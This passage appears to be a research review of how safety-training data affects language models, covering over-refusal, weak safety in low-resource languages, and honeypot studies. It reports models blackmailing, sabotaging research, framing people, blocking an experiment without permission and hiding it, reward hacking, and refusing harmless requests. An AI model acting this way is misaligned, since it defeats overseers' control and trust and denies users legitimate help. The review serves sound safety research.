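| Random mix | 13.2 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 69.2 |
| Adjusted mix | 34.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 69.3 |

With the random mix, MMLU accuracy rose slightly, but over-refusal more than doubled on all four tests. The adjusted mix avoided the increase in over-refusal, but more attacks succeeded. On one test of multi-turn attacks, 63% succeeded, compared with 17% with the random mix. The adjusted mix was 35% harmful conversations, 45% borderline requests and 20% general instructions. If the random mix followed the sizes of the pools, nearly 80% of its examples were harmful conversations, which would explain much of the difference. The comparison is therefore better evidence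 for including enough harmless examples than for the search method.

Model size also affects over-refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment at the company Reflection in which developers enlarged the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and training recipe fixed. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Most experiments with small safety sets used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they may overstate how much a larger model would over-refuse after the same training.

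### Safety in languages with little data

An openly harmful request can become an edge case when it is written in a language that is rare in the safety data. If a safety set of 500 examples is 98% English, a proportion typical of the preference datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, only ten examples cover all other languages. The evidence on language directly concerns safety training, but the studies did not vary the number of safety examples, so they show that protection is uneven across languages, not how using less data affects it.

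*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on harmful requests in five languages. The table shows the percentage of attacks from the MultiJail benchmark that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training with DPO.

| | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
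| After DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 17.1 |

The average fell by half, but there was almost no improvement in Swahili. Results varied with the test, and on a translated version of AdvBench, attack success in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 18.2%. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding of a similar gap between languages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plentiful data but by only 20% in languages with little.

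Miao and colleagues show a case in which a model correctly answers a general question in a language but fails to refuse a harmful request in it, so poor understanding of the language is not the whole explanation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activity for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, the prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that English prompts did.

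English safety data may help more when the model already has some safety behavior in the other language or was pretrained on plenty of text in it. A 2026 review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, identifies pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck in several studies. Model size matters too. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behavior, while smaller models struggled, especially in languages with little data.

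It may be possible to close some of the gap without retraining the whole model. Miao and colleagues identified connections that contribute to refusals in both English and another language, then trained only the parameters involved, less than 1% of the total. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduced attack success in Bengali on MultiJail from 20.3% to 4.1%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 23.8%.

Translating an English safety set is a cheaper remedy, but the translated set covers only the hazards chosen for the English one. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages, adapted to local cultures. For several models, attacks that failed in English succeeded after translation, and the culturally adapted requests exposed failures that translation alone missed.

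## Whether small datasets teach behavior for situations they do not contain

No safety dataset lists every hazard, but if a model can learn from some situations how to behave in others, a small dataset may preserve behavior in some tail situations that it doesn't contain. The best evidence for this kind of learning comes from Anthropic, which matched the effect of a large dataset with one about a twenty-eighth of its size. The evidence is direct because researchers trained language models and tested them in unfamiliar situations. However, most of the studies compare different kinds of data rather than a dataset with a subset of itself.

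### Three million tokens of advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from many companies sometimes misbehaved when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, the model finds out that an employee who plans to wipe it is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Researchers use the term "honeypot" for tests like this, which offer a tempting chance to misbehave.

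In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The team first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which a model resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

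The team then generated better responses to dilemmas of the same type. When generating them, the model had extra instructions in its system prompt (the text a model receives before a conversation starts), for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model still resisted the temptation but also discussed its ethical obligations. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

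In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a number and explains who should decide and what they would need to find out first.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in honeypots |
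|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, model resists and discusses its ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues built the advice dataset in six steps, using Claude for the writing:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, into sections.
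2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude wrote a response, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misbehavior to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. The small dataset of advice conversations therefore worked only with carefully revised responses. With first-draft responses, it reduced misbehavior less than the 30 million tokens of plain dilemmas did.

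### A broader audit

A model trained on dilemmas that resemble a honeypot may learn to handle honeypots and little else. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated alignment audit, in which one model, the auditor, plays the people and tools in many simulated scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for misbehavior. Petri, Anthropic's public tool for such audits, comes with 173 sets of instructions for the auditor and 38 scoring dimensions (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*).

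On an older version of Anthropic's audit, the model trained on advice scored better overall on misaligned behavior than the models trained on the small and large sets of dilemmas. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Models with near-perfect honeypot scores can therefore behave differently in other situations, and in the controlled comparison, the model trained on less data did better.

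An audit can miss behavior that its scenarios don't test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehavior rate of 0% on the original honeypots. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a new scenario, in which an AI lab is about to run an experiment that the model has objected to. In 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission, although it told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

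Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are not a fair way to compare the models. The samples are also small, so a model with no hidden sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 14%. But the scenario shows that training can eliminate misbehavior in one set of dilemmas and leave unauthorized actions in another.

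### Better data or less data?

The 3-million-token dataset is not a subset of the 85-million-token one. They differ in subject, form and how Claude wrote the responses, so the result doesn't show that 82 million of the larger dataset's tokens were redundant. A selection rule applied to the larger dataset could not have found the advice conversations, because they weren't in it.

The two datasets of about 30 million tokens make a fairer comparison. Both contain dilemmas like those in the test, and in both the model does the right thing. Training on the responses that discussed ethics cut misbehavior to 3%, compared with 15% for the other dataset. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. Better responses therefore lowered misbehavior by 12 percentage points at a fixed size. Nearly tripling the size lowered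 it by only about two more, though little misbehavior was left to remove.

The advice data was also closer to the test than it may seem. Before generating scenarios, the team gave Claude a summary of the problem they were worried about, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The honeypots differed in form from the training data because they involved tools and put the model itself under pressure. But the developers already knew what kind of failure they wanted to prevent. They would not know this about an unforeseen hazard.

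Careful writing alone does not seem to explain the effect. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used nearly the same procedure to generate two datasets of about 45 million tokens each, one guided by Claude's constitution and the other by a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. They trained small add-on modules on each dataset, which contained advice and stories but no harmful requests. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the constitution modules improved resistance to jailbreaks, by about 15 percentage points for attacks spread over several turns. The handbook modules reduced resistance to single-turn jailbreaks.

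The most effective version subtracted the handbook module from the constitution module. It improved resistance to multi-turn attacks by about 30 points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. It almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in scenarios with tools, though part of that drop could be due to the modules having made the model somewhat worse at using tools.

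A team at Google DeepMind found the same complication when it adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, training on single-turn advice improved results on four tests unlike the training data. The tests covered delusional users, rule-breaking under pressure to perform, threats to the model's autonomy, and an auditor that pressed the model over five turns. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to Anthropic's models.

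However, narrow data also did harm. The advice contained no tool calls, and training on it sometimes made the model worse at using tools, which can look like a principled refusal in a test. An early dataset included many examples in which the model reasonably asked for clarification, and the model trained on it asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary training data reduced these problems, so the small set of good examples worked best when added to a large, varied dataset.

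### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the honeypot failures occurred because this data did not cover agentic work well enough, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

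Anthropic described a similar gap in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit these flaws, which is known as reward hacking, and then also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that later safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misbehavior on chat-like tests to zero, but that up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

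Dubiński and colleagues found that a much smaller change of context can have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chats. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for them to be formatted as a Python string. The harmless chats had taught the model to behave well in chats, but this didn't fully carry over to prompts that resembled code.

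In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how differently five open models without any special training behaved in chat and with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each request as a plain chat and in versions with tools. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the standard version with tools.

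Command R had a low rate, but it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tools alone may not explain the whole gap, because the tool versions were also worded differently, naming specific tools to use. Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap in all five models but did not close it.

In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), models wrote a refusal in the same turn as about a third of their harmful tool calls. A small pilot in the same study trained models to refuse in text, using data with no tool calls. In some models, this reduced harmful tool use and left normal tool use intact. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones.

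Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the gap by making their training data more varied. They kept the users' messages from their existing chat-based safety tasks but added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. During reinforcement learning, the model's honeypot scores improved faster with these additions than with the plain chats alone. The effect was small but significant. It suggests that a safety dataset can cover more situations by placing the same requests in more varied settings.

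### Teaching through documents

Another way to prepare a model for new situations is to train it on documents about good behavior. Researchers write or generate documents that look like ordinary web text, such as articles and stories, and use them between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this text lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. However, this approach used about a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset.

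OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result with a similar amount of text. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, each describing an AI that makes the right choice in a fictional scenario. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the behavior of models trained on it. For comparison, OpenAI trained a second model on documents about AIs that make the wrong choice, and a third on no extra documents. OpenAI then trained all three on math, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

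The effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the three models ranked as expected. On chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as high as the model trained without the documents. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehavior may simply make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the examples are good or bad.

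OpenAI's version of the blackmail test was an exception. The model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples, and both did better than the model without documents. This agrees with Anthropic's blackmail result, and Anthropic's document experiments did not include most of the tests on which OpenAI found no benefit. The two companies' results are therefore closer than their headlines suggest.

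Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combined documents with demonstrations. In a toy experiment, they trained two copies of a Llama model on the same demonstration chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy went on to favor affordable art and transportation, and the second to favor pro-American positions in politics. Because the chats were identical, the difference came from the documents.

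They then applied the method to agentic dilemmas, using documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. The spec included an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The demonstrations were single-turn chats. The table gives the percentage of misaligned actions when the models worked as email agents.

| Model | Before | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
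|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this result. Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar rate, though this comparison does not count the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached a rate near zero without any documents.

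Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing reduced data, because it varies the number of demonstrations and measures behavior in a situation they do not contain. Without the documents, models trained on fewer demonstrations misbehaved more. A developer who used fewer demonstrations and tested only on chats similar to them could miss the increase in misbehavior.

### When a stated belief does not change behavior

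Training on documents can change what a model says without making it generalize as intended. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model expressed the belief even when challenged, but after it learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

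The same approach worked for creating a new association. The researchers used 59 million tokens of documents to link reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. After learning to reward hack, that model gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form new associations but do not easily override those from pretraining, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

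This fits the cheese experiment, since no strong link between cheese and politics existed beforehand. It fits Anthropic's stories less well, because Kutasov and colleagues used them to weaken an existing expectation that fictional AIs behave badly, and the blackmail rate fell. The results may differ because Anthropic followed its documents with ordinary chat data, whereas Jose and Stastny followed theirs with training that rewarded cheating.

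### Rewarding good behavior

OpenAI had more success when it rewarded good behavior directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, and wrote grading criteria for each. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

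The trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The model became less deceptive when using tools, although the new data did not train for good behavior with tools.

A stricter test limited the new data to health. The model trained on it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Medical conversations contain no such tasks, so the model must have learned something more general than how to give medical advice.

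To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original method improved results on seven. As in Anthropic's ablation, the users' messages stayed the same, and the benefit largely disappeared when the standard for a good response changed. Selecting data only for varied prompts would not account for that standard.

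The gains came with more refusals, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals do not explain the whole improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both models answered. But the added refusals in everyday chats could fall mostly on harmless requests that look dangerous. The 5% is also a share of a large training run, so the dataset may still contain many examples.

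### Why the results differ

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | New data | Training that followed | Result far from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | 3 million tokens of revised conversations | None | Honeypot misbehavior from 22% to 1% |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens of documents about a spec | Demonstrations of the spec | Misaligned actions from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
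| OpenAI, documents | 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | No clear difference on agentic tests |
| Jose and Stastny | 200 million tokens that excuse cheating | Rewards for cheating | More misalignment |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% of reinforcement learning data | None, trained together with the usual data | 44 of 53 tests improved |

The smallest dataset had one of the largest effects and the largest had almost none, so the amount of text does not explain the results. Whether the model practiced the behavior explains part of the difference. In the successful experiments, the model trained on its own role in a conversation, either by imitating good responses or by earning rewards for them. OpenAI's documents only described other AIs, and no safety training followed to connect those descriptions to the model's own behavior. Li and colleagues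 found that documents achieved little without demonstrations, which supports this explanation.

The tests also differ. Anthropic and Li and colleagues measured misbehavior in dilemmas about self-preservation and conflicting goals, and both had designed their data with such failures in mind. OpenAI's document experiment also tested for cheating on impossible coding tasks and for several types of covert rule-breaking. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. Jagadeesh and colleagues did reduce reward hacking, but they rewarded honesty during reinforcement learning, the stage where models usually learn to cheat.

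Differences between the models may also affect the results, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the other factors. The experiments used Claude, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI models of different sizes. A model that misbehaves in 68% of runs at the start has more room to improve than one that already scores high, as all three OpenAI models did on the multiple-choice questions. To settle the question, researchers would have to train a separate copy of the same model on each of these datasets, then give every copy the same safety training and the same tests.

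### Reasons and variety in place of volume

Explaining the reasons for a behavior can replace much of the training data, at least when the behavior follows from a principle. The strongest support is the drop from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment with datasets of about equal size. Changing the prompts used in training can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the misalignment that came with cheating fell by 75% to 90% when the system prompt during training described cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a short prompt, although 200 million tokens of documents with much the same message had failed to produce it. The benefit is not certain, because Jose and Stastny also cite a team that found none. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such prompts can leave misbehavior that returns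 when a later prompt resembles the one from training.

Detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data. One spec had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misaligned actions, but the explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. OpenAI's documents also described why the AI made its choice, yet they had little effect on distant tests. Reasons seem to work more reliably when they shape the responses a model learns to give than when they are only described in its training documents.

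The evidence that variety helps is weaker. Tool descriptions sped up Anthropic's safety training somewhat, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, advice and reinforcement learning added to one another. The health-only experiment is evidence against it, since training on a single domain improved behavior in many others. But the traits tested in that data still varied, so covering different ways of going wrong may matter more than covering different subjects.

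Principles do not cover every rare situation, though. A model that has learned why human oversight matters can apply this in a power plant or a law office, but it can't work out from respect for users' values which loan the homeowner could accept, or which questions about household chemicals a company wants it to refuse. Someone still has to provide examples or state the rule for these situations.
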